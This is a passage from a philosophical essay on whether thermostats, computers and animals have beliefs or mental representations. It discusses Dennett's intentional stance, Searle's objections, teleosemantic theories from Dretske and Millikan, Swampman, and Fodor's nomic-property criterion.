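Daniel Dennett had proposed a similar view in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and developed it in *True Believers* (1981). He describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

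Dennett makes a bolder claim than McCarthy. He holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and that there is nothing more to being one.

This seems to count too many things as believers. We could explain why a lectern stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance doesn't help us predict anything about it that we couldn't already predict. But an ideal physicist might not need the stance to predict people either. Robert Nozick imagined Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers, and asked whether we would be believers from their point of view.

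Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern if they didn't see what different ways of doing the same thing have in common. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded the same way. Dennett holds that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

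This answer works better for the stockbroker than for one thermostat. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses a "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. We can unify them by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. A bimetal thermostat seems to fail this test, because the bending of its strip already explains every time it starts the furnace.

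### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett also thinks it is too generous to credit a plain thermostat with beliefs about heat or boilers. With a different sensor and output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, we should say only that it believes some A is too F, and that if it wants A to be less F, it should do K. These letters, like the marks a and b, can stand for many things.

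He then imagines giving the device more connections to the world:

- It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are.
- It learns some geography, so that if it finds out it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold.
- It chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping.

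With each addition, fewer interpretations fit. A device that draws conclusions from shivering people and shops for fuel would be poorly suited to regulating a train's speed. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, though Dennett says that others always remain possible in principle. The richer device also responds to changes in its surroundings. If someone connected a plain thermostat to a water tank, it would carry on as before, but the richer one would detect the change and adjust its internal state.

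Dennett says there is "no magic moment" in this process when real representation begins. In his view, even the plain thermostat has a minimal representation of the world, and people differ from it in degree. He adds that the difference is so great that we learn very little about a person's internal organisation by understanding a thermostat's.

Searle argued that the symbols in the Chinese room could equally be chess moves or stock-market predictions. Dennett's example suggests that only systems with few connections and little to do can be reinterpreted so freely. Adding connections and tasks narrows the possible interpretations, but not necessarily to one. Dennett says the thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because the thermostat is fastened to that boiler. Defenders of the robot reply appealed to the same kind of causal link, and Searle would object again that the system doesn't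 know what it is fastened to. Dennett thinks people are in the same position. If the universe contained an exact duplicate of your house, your belief that the boiler is on would be about the one in your own cellar because that is where you live, even though you couldn't tell the two apart.

### The two-bitser

Searle could reply that the householder's belief is intrinsically about the boiler, while the thermostat's state is about the boiler only because people use it that way. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) tries to remove this difference with the example of a drinks machine he calls a "two-bitser", after the American slang for a quarter-dollar.

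A company builds the machine to accept US quarters. When someone inserts one, the machine goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, which we can take to mean that it has detected a genuine US quarter. It isn't perfect, so some worthless slugs, which he calls objects of kind K, also put it into Q. Suppose the company now sends the machine to Panama, where the local quarter-balboa has the same effect on it as a US quarter. The machine's workings haven't changed, but different coins now count as mistakes:

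| Object inserted | Machine's state | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Q | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Q | Mistake | Correct |
| Object of kind K | Q | Mistake | Mistake |

Q's meaning could have changed when the ship docked, when the new owner chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, or when the first customer bought a drink. Dennett thinks that once we know what people designed, chose and used the machine for, there is no deeper fact to discover.

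Searle can agree with all of this, because he already thinks that a machine's intentionality is derived. To extend the argument to people, Dennett imagines a man moved without his knowledge to a planet whose animals look just like horses but belong to a different species. When the man sees one and thinks "horse", he may be mistaken, or his thought may now be about the local animals. Believers in original intentionality expect a fact about the man himself to settle which it is. Dennett sees no more reason to expect such a fact here than in the case of the vending machine moved to Panama.

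Dennett supports this with a story in which someone who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century has his body put into hibernation and builds a robot to protect it until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans of its own, but its purposes derive from his. Dennett then suggests that natural selection built us in much the same way, as machines for preserving our genes, so if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

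Unlike the robot's builder, natural selection has no purpose in mind. If derived intentionality must come from something that already has intentionality, ours can't derive from natural selection. Dennett therefore has to say that a mindless process can supply a standard by which a state counts as correct or mistaken. If he is right, we could just as well call our intentionality original and say that it has a mindless origin. Whichever label we use, Searle could no longer exclude a machine merely because its states have a history of design and use. He would have to identify something else that people have and the two-bitser lacks.

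### Why people credit tools with beliefs

We say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. Searle thinks we naturally describe tools metaphorically in terms that fit us because they are extensions of our purposes. We design a thermostat to do something we would otherwise do because of our own beliefs and desires. When we say that it believes the room is cold, he thinks we are really talking about ourselves, just as someone who says "'Es regnet' means it's raining" is talking about what German speakers mean. He accuses McCarthy of confusing these observer-relative ascriptions with claims about real mental states.

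The thermostat's dial supports Searle's account. "Too cold" means too cold for somebody, and the person who set the dial decided what counts as too cold. The thermostat's one goal is thus quite plausibly hers. This explanation is less convincing for things that nobody designed. Dennett quotes an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one. Searle could call this a metaphor too, but our purposes don't explain why we describe lightning this way.

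Searle also says that observer-relative ascriptions always depend on the intrinsic intentionality of the observers. If a belief existed only because somebody took up a stance, that person's beliefs would need somebody else's stance, and so on without end. Dennett avoids this regress by holding that the patterns are objective. On his view, the stockbroker has beliefs because the stance would predict his behavior, whether or not anyone adopts it.

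John Marshall suggested that science might overturn the claim that thermostats have no beliefs, as it had overturned the ordinary idea that tables are solid. Searle answered that physicists discovered new facts about tables, whereas we already know the relevant facts about thermostats. To show that thermostats have beliefs in the sense that Searle does, we would have to discover, for example, that by some miracle they had nervous systems capable of supporting mental states. He added that thermostats would still have no beliefs in our present sense even if scientists later adopted a concept that put people and thermostats on a single continuum.

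McCarthy and Searle agree about how a thermostat works and disagree about what "believes" adds to the description. McCarthy chose the thermostat because we can understand it without the concept of belief. Searle is probably right that no discovery about metal strips will settle whether a thermostat has beliefs, but this counts against Marshall more than against McCarthy. The example of the nervous system doesn't help Searle in his disagreement with McCarthy, because in using it he assumes that a belief requires more than the right relations between a room, an internal state and a furnace.

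### Does a difference of degree answer Searle?

In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Dennett pointed out that a computer in charge of an oil refinery really controls it, rather than just simulating control. If a program could control a human body in all its activities, he could see nothing more that the body would need to have a mind. Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed by different means, and that two systems might behave the same even though only one has mental states. In a footnote, he complained that Dennett believes nothing literally has any intrinsic mental states. Searle was right about "intrinsic", but Dennett does say that people literally have beliefs, and that these are objective.

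Searle demands that facts about the systems themselves decide which of them have minds. Dennett can meet this demand, because the patterns of behavior that justify attributing beliefs exist whether or not anyone notices them. McCarthy can meet it only in part, because facts about a machine settle whether ascribing beliefs to it is legitimate, but whether the ascription is useful also depends on the people making it. Searle also demands that a theory of the mind exclude thermostats, which both Dennett and McCarthy reject.

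Those who accept that a thermostat has beliefs can answer Searle's complaint that such a theory can't explain how minds differ from thermostats. An enriched thermostat has more ways of detecting the temperature, uses that information in more ways, and would work in fewer other settings. We can investigate these differences, and they are real even though they come in degrees, just as some rooms are too cold to sit in even though temperature is a matter of degree.

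Someone who wants a sharper boundary for what counts as having beliefs could adopt Bennett's condition, which seems to exclude the bimetal thermostat and include the hungry animal. Searle still wouldn't be satisfied, because the enriched thermostat would probably meet the condition too, and would do so because of its organisation and its connections to the world. He and Dennett would therefore still disagree even if both accepted that the bimetal thermostat believes nothing.

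Dennett can respond to the dilemma by accepting the semantic reading of "information processing" and holding that computers satisfy it. On his view, a computer's states have as much meaning as its organisation and its connections to the world can support, which for a thermostat is very little. He can also distinguish between some of the items on Searle's list, because the intentional stance works far better for a chess computer than for a rainstorm.

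But treating belief as a useful description makes the claim that computers have beliefs less exciting than strong AI's defenders wanted, since they hoped a program would explain how people understand stories. McCarthy himself objected that a program that understands isn't a theory of understanding, any more than a man who understands is. Dennett likewise says we know the intentional strategy works on people, but we don't yet know how the machinery in our heads makes it work.

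## Denying that thermostats represent: error, function and history

In "If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works", Fred Dretske wants a theory of the mind that works like a recipe. A recipe for candy can't include candy, and a recipe for thought can't include anybody's "interpretive attitudes or explanatory stances", since only a thinker can have those. He seems to have Dennett in mind. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi that quotes the essay at length, Dretske accepts Searle's conclusion from the Chinese room that shuffling symbols doesn't produce understanding. He therefore asks what we would have to add.

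He and the philosopher Ruth Millikan adopt the semantic reading of "information processing", on which a system needs states with meaning. They agree with Searle that a thermostat's states have no meaning of their own, and they try to specify what would give a state meaning. They look to facts that hold whether or not anybody notices them, such as what the state indicates, what it is for, and how it came to be there, and their answers don't rule out every machine.

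### Information that cannot be false

Searle thinks that what goes into a stomach or a hurricane is information only for an observer who treats it that way. Many cognitive scientists also thought of information as something that minds assign to meaningless events. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, objects that this assumes what we want to explain. We want to know how some physical systems come to interpret things, so we can't begin with interpreters. He defines information without them. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

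P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The second condition means that a signal doesn't carry information the receiver already has. In Dretske's chess example, you learn that your opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If you already know that it could have moved to only one other square, the signal also carries the information that it is on that other square. Dretske leaves k out of his account of the simplest mental states because knowledge is itself about things, so the account can't assume it.

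In the earlier example, the room is cold half the time. If the thermostat's contact closes only when the room is cold, a closed contact carries the information that the room is cold. When the corroded contact closes, the probability that the room is cold is 0.9, so it does not carry this information at all, even though it carries 0.53 bits in Shannon's sense.

Dretske insists on a probability of 1 partly because he thinks a perfect copy of a signal should carry all the information in the original. Suppose 0.9 were enough, and a relay copies the position of the corroded contact correctly 90% of the time. The relay would carry the information that the contact is closed, and the contact would carry the information that the room is cold. But the probability of a cold room when the relay is closed is only 0.82, so the relay wouldn't carry the information that the room is cold, even though each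 link in the chain meets the 0.9 threshold.

A lower threshold would also let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying their combination. If the threshold were 90%, a signal could make it 91% likely that the room is cold and 91% likely that the window is open, but less than 90% likely that both are true. Dretske adds that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would weaken the connection between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, it is 94% likely to be red, but you don't know that it is red until you look.

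The drawback of this strict definition is that information can't be false. If a contact sometimes closes in a warm room, its closing never carries the information that the room is cold, even when the room is cold. So when it closes in a warm room, it hasn't given false information.

Beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief has to allow for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* shows how this requirement also defeats the simple theory that a mental state represents whatever causes it. If you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat, the theory implies that your "cat" state represents cats or crumpled paper, so you have made no mistake. Any apparent error becomes a correct representation of something broader. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "cats or crumpled paper".

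Dretske nonetheless thinks that simple instruments already have some original intentionality. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Dretske's Compass* sets out his argument. A compass indicates magnetic north, but even if polar bears live there, it doesn't indicate where polar bears live. At a zoo, it would still point north rather than towards the bears. Whether a compass indicates a place thus depends on how we describe the place, just as someone can believe that a man is her cousin without believing that he is Susan's husband, even if he is both. Dretske takes this feature to be a mark of intentionality.

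But the same feature also appears in cases where nothing is about anything. Suppose the only round thing in a box is also the only red thing in it. It rolls because it is round, not because it is red, but its rolling isn't about roundness. At most, the compass example shows that indication shares one feature with belief, but indication still lacks the possibility of error.

### What a state is for

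Dretske's repair, in "Misrepresentation" (1986), begins with a faulty doorbell. In Feser's (2010) summary, when the bell rings with nobody at the door, we still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button. The ringing doesn't indicate this, because nobody has, but its function is to let us know when somebody presses the button, and a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. Dretske therefore proposes that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and misrepresents when it occurs without that thing.

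The doorbell gets its function from us, so its meaning is derived. Dretske found an example of a function that nobody had assigned in some marine bacteria that oxygen can kill. They contain tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up towards the oxygen and die, which looks like a mistake that doesn't depend on any function people have assigned.

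Dretske then saw that the magnets' function was unclear. It might be to indicate where there is little oxygen, in which case the bar magnet leads them into error. But it might only be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they do correctly until the bacteria die. McCarthy's candle raises the same problem, because when the child holds it under the thermostat, the strip could be misrepresenting the temperature of the room or correctly representing the temperature of the air beside it.

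We can ask the manufacturer what a thermostat's state is meant to represent. For the bacterium, Dretske at first answered that nothing settles what its state represents, and that only creatures capable of learning can represent something definite. If an animal can always learn another way to detect food, there is no fixed list of smells and shapes that its "food" state could represent instead of food. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is eventually complete. The proposal would also make it hard to explain how an animal's inborn senses can misrepresent anything. Dretske later dropped the learning requirement for representation in general, but kept it for representations whose meaning helps to explain behaviour.

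### The thermostat and the rat

That requirement is central to Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988), which treats beliefs as maps by which we steer. Stich describes the account in *Building Belief* (1990). The bimetal strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature, and the designer gave it the function of doing so, so it represents the temperature on Dretske's definition. He denies only that the thermostat does this on its own account, since its function comes only from the designer's choice.

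A rat in a Skinner box can get food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain, which Stich calls C, indicates that the light is on. Before training, C has no connection with pressing the bar. Because pressing brings food when C occurs, conditioning makes C a cause of pressing. C comes to control the rat's behaviour because of what it indicates, and so acquires the function of indicating that the light is on, without anyone having to assign that function. If C later occurs when the light is off, the rat itself has made a mistake.

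Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses a thermostat to explain the distinction between triggering and structuring causes, on which this account relies. A triggering cause sets off an effect, as a drop in temperature starts the furnace. A structuring cause is whatever arranged things so that this trigger has this effect. In the thermostat's case it is the person who did the wiring, and in the rat's it is the fact that C went with the light during training.

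An engineer chooses a bimetal strip because it indicates the temperature, so the correlation also helps to explain the thermostat's wiring, but only through the engineer's beliefs. If she had wrongly believed that a plain copper wire bends in the cold, she would have connected that instead. The rat's learning, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone knowing what C indicates.

Dretske had already applied similar reasoning to computers in *Machines and the mental* (1985). He cited Searle's attack on artificial intelligence with approval and held that even the most sophisticated computers of the day lacked something essential to a rational agent. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, summarises Dretske's view as being that people respond to the meanings of symbols, while animals and machines respond only to the symbols. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986)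 similarly argues that computers doing arithmetic don't really deal with numerical information, because symbols are information only if they matter to whatever manipulates them. Searle had said much the same about the "4" on the screen.

Beckermann objects that a symbol's meaning is not one of its causal properties, even when a person reads it. A vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight, not its value. If brain cells respond only to the electrical and chemical properties of other cells, meaning seems to have no causal role in people either.

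The distinction between triggering and structuring causes gives Dretske an answer. The value of a quarter doesn't push anything inside the machine, but it explains why someone built a machine that responds to objects of that size. Similarly, the meaning of C doesn't move the rat's paw, but what C indicated in the past explains why C now moves it. This answer also groups the trained rat with humans rather than machines, although in 1985 Dretske had classed animals with machines.

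He excludes computers because programmers decided what their states would stand for and do, much as the engineer did for the thermostat. His reason would apply equally to computers not made of silicon. A machine whose states gained control of its behaviour because of what they indicated would be more like the rat, and philosophers disagree about whether training gives a neural network such states.

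### What does the rat's state represent?

Stich doubted that indication and function together could settle what a state represents. While the light is on, C also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch, that the power grid is working, and that pressing the bar will produce food. He accepted that C doesn't have the function of indicating the state of the power grid. But he saw no way to decide whether its function is to indicate that the light is on or that pressing the bar will produce food, and Dretske had offered no analysis of functions that would help.

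Stich also imagined a species of bird that lives across a whole region and learns to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. Viceroys, which look like monarchs but lack the foul-tasting substance, are common at one end of the region and become rarer towards the other. Where there are no viceroys, a bird's warning state indicates monarchs, but where viceroys are common, it indicates only that the butterfly is a monarch or a viceroy. When a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, it could have mistaken the viceroy for a monarch or correctly recognised a monarch-or-viceroy, and there seems to be no principled place to draw the line between the two cases.

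Strict indication causes another problem, because C can acquire the function of indicating the light only if it indicates the light during training. That requires a probability of 1, at least under training conditions. If a reflection from the experimenter's watch produces C even once, Dretske has to say either that C never indicated the light or that the reflection doesn't count. He can't exclude it merely because it fooled the rat, since he is trying to explain what it is for a rat to be fooled. *Indication and adaptation* (Godfrey-Smith, 1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails, but that parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

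### Millikan's consumers

Millikan's 1984 theory doesn't require reliable signals. She begins with functions, which in her view depend on history. Roughly, the function of an organ is whatever earlier organs of its kind did that caused natural selection to preserve them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so pumping is the function. A heart that can't pump still has this function, because the function depends on what earlier hearts did.

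A thing can persist because of one of its effects without that effect being its function. The philosopher Larry Wright, who worked out an early theory of this kind, faced the case of a man who grips a live electric pole. The current prevents him from letting go, so his grip persists because it lets the current through. Wright's original definition implied that letting the current through was the function of his grip. Most later theories avoid the problem by requiring a history of selection.

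Millikan then distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, which is whatever uses the signal. The philosopher David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, explains the distinction with the alarm calls of monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm, and look down when they hear a snake alarm. The monkey that calls is the producer, and those that respond are the consumers. A call represents the circumstance in which the consumers' response would help them survive, so what it represents depends on the consumers. Running up a tree is a good response to a leopard, so the call that causes the monkeys to do this means that there is a leopard.

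In Millikan's example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and the others dive. Suppose beavers slap at falling branches more often than at predators. On Dretske's definition, the splash wouldn't indicate danger. For Millikan, it would still mean danger, even though most splashes would be false alarms, because diving helped earlier beavers only when danger was present, and did so often enough for the habit to survive.

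The same distinction applies inside an animal, where the producer may be part of the visual system and the consumer a part that controls movement. It could also apply to a thermostat, with the strip as producer and the furnace circuit as consumer. Manufacturers have copied thermostat designs because earlier thermostats started furnaces in cold rooms, but they did this on purpose. A theory of original intentionality can't rely on anyone's purposes, so the relevant selection has to be something like natural selection or learning, which requires no prior thought.

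### Fly, food or small dark thing

A frog will snap at almost anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. Since frogs need food, the state that causes the snap surely has some function, but theories of this family disagree about what it represents. What counts as a mistake depends on the answer:

| The frog snaps at | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
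| An edible beetle | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| A rolling lead pellet | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog's brain represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all the small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond are flies, a frog that snaps at one snaps at the other, and does equally well under either description. We could pick a description ourselves, but then the meaning would depend on us. The marks a and b and the symbols in the Chinese room raised the same problem.

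The usual answer appeals to causes. Hearts that pump also thump, but selection preserved hearts because they pump, so selection can depend on only one of two properties that always occur together. This is a good answer to Fodor's general point, but it doesn't settle what the frog represents. Frogs that detected small, dark, moving things caught food by doing so, and the food kept them alive. The prey's look and its nourishment both helped cause the mechanism to be selected, so neither is a mere side effect like the thumping.

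Millikan says the state means "frog food", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped. Her critics ask why it doesn't mean something more specific, such as "uninfected food with no crow about". An infected fly would have done those ancestors no good, and neither would a healthy one with a crow standing nearby.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski gave a stranger example. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs whenever they see red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads as a result. Millikan's theory implies that the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", and she accepts this. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu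 would eagerly approach it, and they might not recognise a snorf if they met one. It seems more natural to say that they see red and know nothing about snorf.

Karen Neander, who defended her own version in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), looks at the producer instead. She argues that the frog's visual system has the function of entering a particular state in response to certain things. It has never been able to respond to nourishment as such, so natural selection can't have preserved it for doing so. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and the kimu's state represents red. On this account, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no visual mistake, but a frog with a certain kind of brain damage does when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

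Neander's answer fits scientific theories of vision better than Millikan's, because those theories start with features that an eye can detect. It is less helpful with thoughts about hidden properties, or with thoughts about tomorrow, since tomorrow's events have not yet caused anything. Dennett and Papineau think there may be no single correct answer for a creature as simple as a frog. This seems reasonable for frogs, but a person can think she sees a fly without thinking she sees a small dark thing, and a theory of human thought has to distinguish these thoughts.

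Human thoughts also extend far beyond anything that helped our ancestors to survive. Quarks, for example, are everywhere, so evolution cannot have selected a mechanism for detecting them in some places and not others. Millikan replies that a mechanism with an old function can give new functions to its products. An octopus may produce a skin pattern that no octopus has produced before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal against its current background. She thinks learning mechanisms can likewise produce concepts of new things. Nobody has yet shown in detail how this would work for quarks or democracy, though rival theories of meaning have the same problem.

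### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson described Swampman, an exact physical replica of Davidson that forms when particles come together by accident. Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell the two apart. But natural selection did not shape Swampman's organs, and he has learned nothing. If functions depend on history, nothing in him has a function. On Dretske's and Millikan's theories, he therefore has no beliefs, and when he says that it is raining, his words mean nothing.

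Many people find this hard to believe. Searle's account avoids this conclusion because he attributes intentionality to the brain's causal powers, and Swampman's brain has all the causal powers of Davidson's.

Dretske replies that our instincts about such cases are unreliable. He imagines a storm in a junkyard that produces a perfect copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of what looks like its fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to show the amount of fuel, or anything else, so it hasn't failed to do anything, even though we want to say it's broken. The reply is more persuasive about the gauge than about Swampman, who would seem to most of us to be thinking, whatever his origins.

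Millikan and Neander say that the Swampman objection misunderstands the kind of theory they are offering. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and a liquid that only looked and tasted like water would not be water, whatever people called it. Similarly, if it turns out that history explains how the states of real animals can be correct or mistaken, then Swampman has only something that looks like thought. This answer would be fair if the theory were as well established as the chemistry, but Swampman is one of the cases people want to test it against.

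Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), softens the result by accepting functions that come from learning or from helping an individual organism to persist, as well as those that come from natural selection. Swampman would still represent nothing when he first appeared, so his first remark about the weather remains a problem. But he would start to acquire representations as his successes and failures began to shape his behaviour, so a conversation a month later may not be a problem. Dretske's account of the rat suggests a similar answer.

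### Do functions depend on an observer?

Searle attacked the foundation of all these theories in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), where he argued that functions are always relative to observers. It is a plain fact that the heart pumps blood, but in his view, to call pumping its function is also to say that we value survival and reproduction. If we valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, we would say that the heart's function was to thump, and the loudest hearts would be the best.

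If Searle is right, Dretske's and Millikan's accounts of meaning are circular. They explain meaning by functions, but functions would depend on the values of observers, whose thoughts already have meaning. The rat's C would also represent the light only in the way that the thermostat's strip represents the temperature.

Defenders of these theories reply that by "function" they mean an effect that explains past selection. Hearts spread because they pumped, and this would be true even if everyone valued thumping above all else. Searle anticipated this reply and argued that anyone who defines functions by their causes in this way can no longer speak of malfunction, because a heart that stops has only done something different from what its ancestors did. He thought we could call this a failure only by bringing in our values.

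How much this matters depends on what misrepresentation requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that defenders of these theories don't claim that a heart ought to pump. They need only a difference between what a thing does and what things of its kind did when selection preserved them. That difference seems enough for error. A false belief fails to match the world, and we can say so without claiming that anyone ought to hold true beliefs. Searle may well be right that the everyday word "malfunction" expresses disapproval, but these theories don't depend on that.

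His objection has more force if we ask why past selection should be the standard. Biologists also use "function" for what a part contributes to whatever activity of the whole they want to explain. Functions of this kind depend partly on the investigator's interests, and some philosophers think that biology needs no others. Millikan would have to show that selection explains something about representation that no other standard explains. Values don't settle whether it does, because the question is which theory works best.

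Philosophers disagree about how well the theories work. In his blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero Piccinini recalls three philosophers connected with Rutgers University telling him that people there generally regarded the project as a failure because nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. Piccinini thought that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress, and reports that the philosophers he spoke to treated him as hopelessly naive.

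### A thermostat that nobody built

These theories deny the thermostat any meaning of its own because of where it came from, regardless of how it works. This causes a difficulty, because the human body has a thermostat too. Some cells in the brain change their rate of firing with the temperature of the blood, and their activity makes us sweat or shiver. Natural selection preserved this arrangement because it kept our ancestors at a safe temperature. On Millikan's account, the activity of these cells seems to represent the temperature, with a meaning that doesn't come from an engineer, since she doesn't require the consumer of a signal to be a thinking system.

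Dretske can say that the cells represent the temperature but that this does not amount to a belief, because they didn't gain control of sweating through learning. Lockery and Stich (1989) suggest more generally that there may be several quite different kinds of representation, each of which helps explain intelligent behaviour, and that we shouldn't treat the simple ones merely as small models of human thought. Searle could accept this if the simple kinds had nothing to do with minds. But he asked what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat, and a theory that appeals only to history distinguishes the thermostat on the wall from the one in the brain, although they do much the same job in much the same way. Anyone who thinks that neither of them represents anything has to look for the difference in what a system can do.

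## Denying that thermostats represent: flexible response and perceptual constancy

Other philosophers look for the difference in what a system can do now. Jerry Fodor, Tyler Burge, Kim Sterelny and William Ramsey each describe an ability that people have and a metal strip lacks, but they disagree about which ability matters. Their disagreement is clearest when the thermostat is more sophisticated.

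A programmable thermostat has an electronic temperature sensor, a clock and a stored schedule, such as 20 °C from seven in the morning and 16 °C at night. A learning thermostat has temperature sensors in several rooms and one outdoors, motion detectors, and a model of how quickly the house loses heat, which it improves over time.

### Fodor's crumpled shirt

Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on internal representations. Critics asked what would stop someone from ascribing representations to simpler and simpler things. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, describes the worry that Fodor would have no good reason to deny them even to paper clips. Fodor replied in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986) by drawing the line according to the kinds of property a creature can respond to.

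Fodor calls properties that figure in laws of nature, such as temperature and light intensity, "nomic". Being a crumpled shirt is a nonnomic property. Plenty of laws apply to a crumpled shirt, since it has a weight and a chemical composition, but none applies to it because it is a crumpled shirt. Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, finds this unsurprising because there are so many physically different ways to be a crumpled shirt.

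A paramecium is a single-celled organism that, in Fodor's example, moves away from bright light. A law connects the intensity of the light with the movement, much as a law connects the temperature of a metal strip with its bending. But when a woman sees a crumpled shirt and gets out the iron, no law connects crumpled shirts with ironing. Fodor explains her behaviour in three steps:

1. The shirt has nomic properties, such as the pattern of light it reflects, and these put her senses into certain states.
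2. Those states serve as the premises of an unconscious inference, which concludes that the thing is a crumpled shirt.
3. This conclusion is a representation. A law can connect it with ironing, given her other mental states, although no law connects the shirt itself with ironing.

A creature that responds to nonnomic properties, meaning properties that don't figure in laws, must represent things. Fodor thinks that paramecia and thermostats don't represent anything, because every property they respond to figures in a law. Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar argument about people who witness a car accident and go for help.

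Varied behaviour isn't enough to meet Fodor's criterion. Campbell mentions a cheap chess computer that responds to the same move differently on levels 1 and 2, though nobody would say it believes it should play better on level 2. Similarly, at 18 °C a programmable thermostat starts the furnace at eight in the morning but not at midnight, and its clock and schedule fully account for the difference.

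### Does the shirt do any work?

Campbell objects that Fodor's explanation gives the shirt no explanatory role. If the light causes the sensory states, and these cause the conclusion, we can explain why the woman irons without mentioning that she in fact saw a crumpled shirt. Similarly, someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance would have made the same call if the crash had been a Hollywood stunt. His belief that it was an accident explains the call.

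Fodor expected such doubts and answered that it is "loopy" to deny that we see shirts. Campbell can agree that we see them, but he objects that we can't tell whether a creature is responding to a nonnomic property unless we already know whether it has representations. Paramecia usually flee the sun, and being the sun is a nonnomic property, since another star with the same mass and radiation would affect them in the same way. Why not say that they recognise the sun and mistake a lamp for it?

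Fodor suggests that a creature is probably responding to the shirt if it says "that's a crumpled shirt", if creatures with different knowledge behave differently in front of the same thing, or if the behaviour follows crumpled shirts more closely than it follows any particular pattern of light. Campbell thinks such signs are evidence that nonnomic properties matter only if they are already evidence of representation. This seems right about speech, but we could check the correlation without assuming representation, by changing the light on crumpled shirts. Even so, the caller's behaviour correlates better with "accidents or convincing stunts" than with accidents, so relying on correlation alone brings back the disjunction problem.

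Fodor's later theory of meaning caused him another difficulty. On this theory, as described in Rey's *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* (2018), a symbol gets its content from a lawful connection with something in the world. If a thought is about crumpled shirts because a law connects it with crumpled shirts, then being a crumpled shirt is a nomic property after all. Louise Antony and Joseph Levine took up this conflict in *The Nomic and the Robust* (1991). One possible reply is that the law about shirts holds only because of an intervening inference, whereas temperature acts on the thermostat's strip directly. Inference would then separate systems that represent from those that don't, and we would need to know what counts as an inference.

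Nothing in Fodor's criterion excludes computers. Software that picks out shirts in photographs uses the brightness of individual pixels to detect a property, being a shirt, that no physical law mentions. Fodor thought that mental processes were formal operations that a machine could carry out. But Rey reports that Fodor doubted whether computation could explain general reasoning, in which any belief may bear on any other. For example, someone who sees a heap of cloth might leave it alone because she remembers that her host is a sculptor. This doubt is about how well computers can draw such conclusions, and a machine that draws them badly could still meet Fodor's criterion, as people do.

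### Burge and the size of a person

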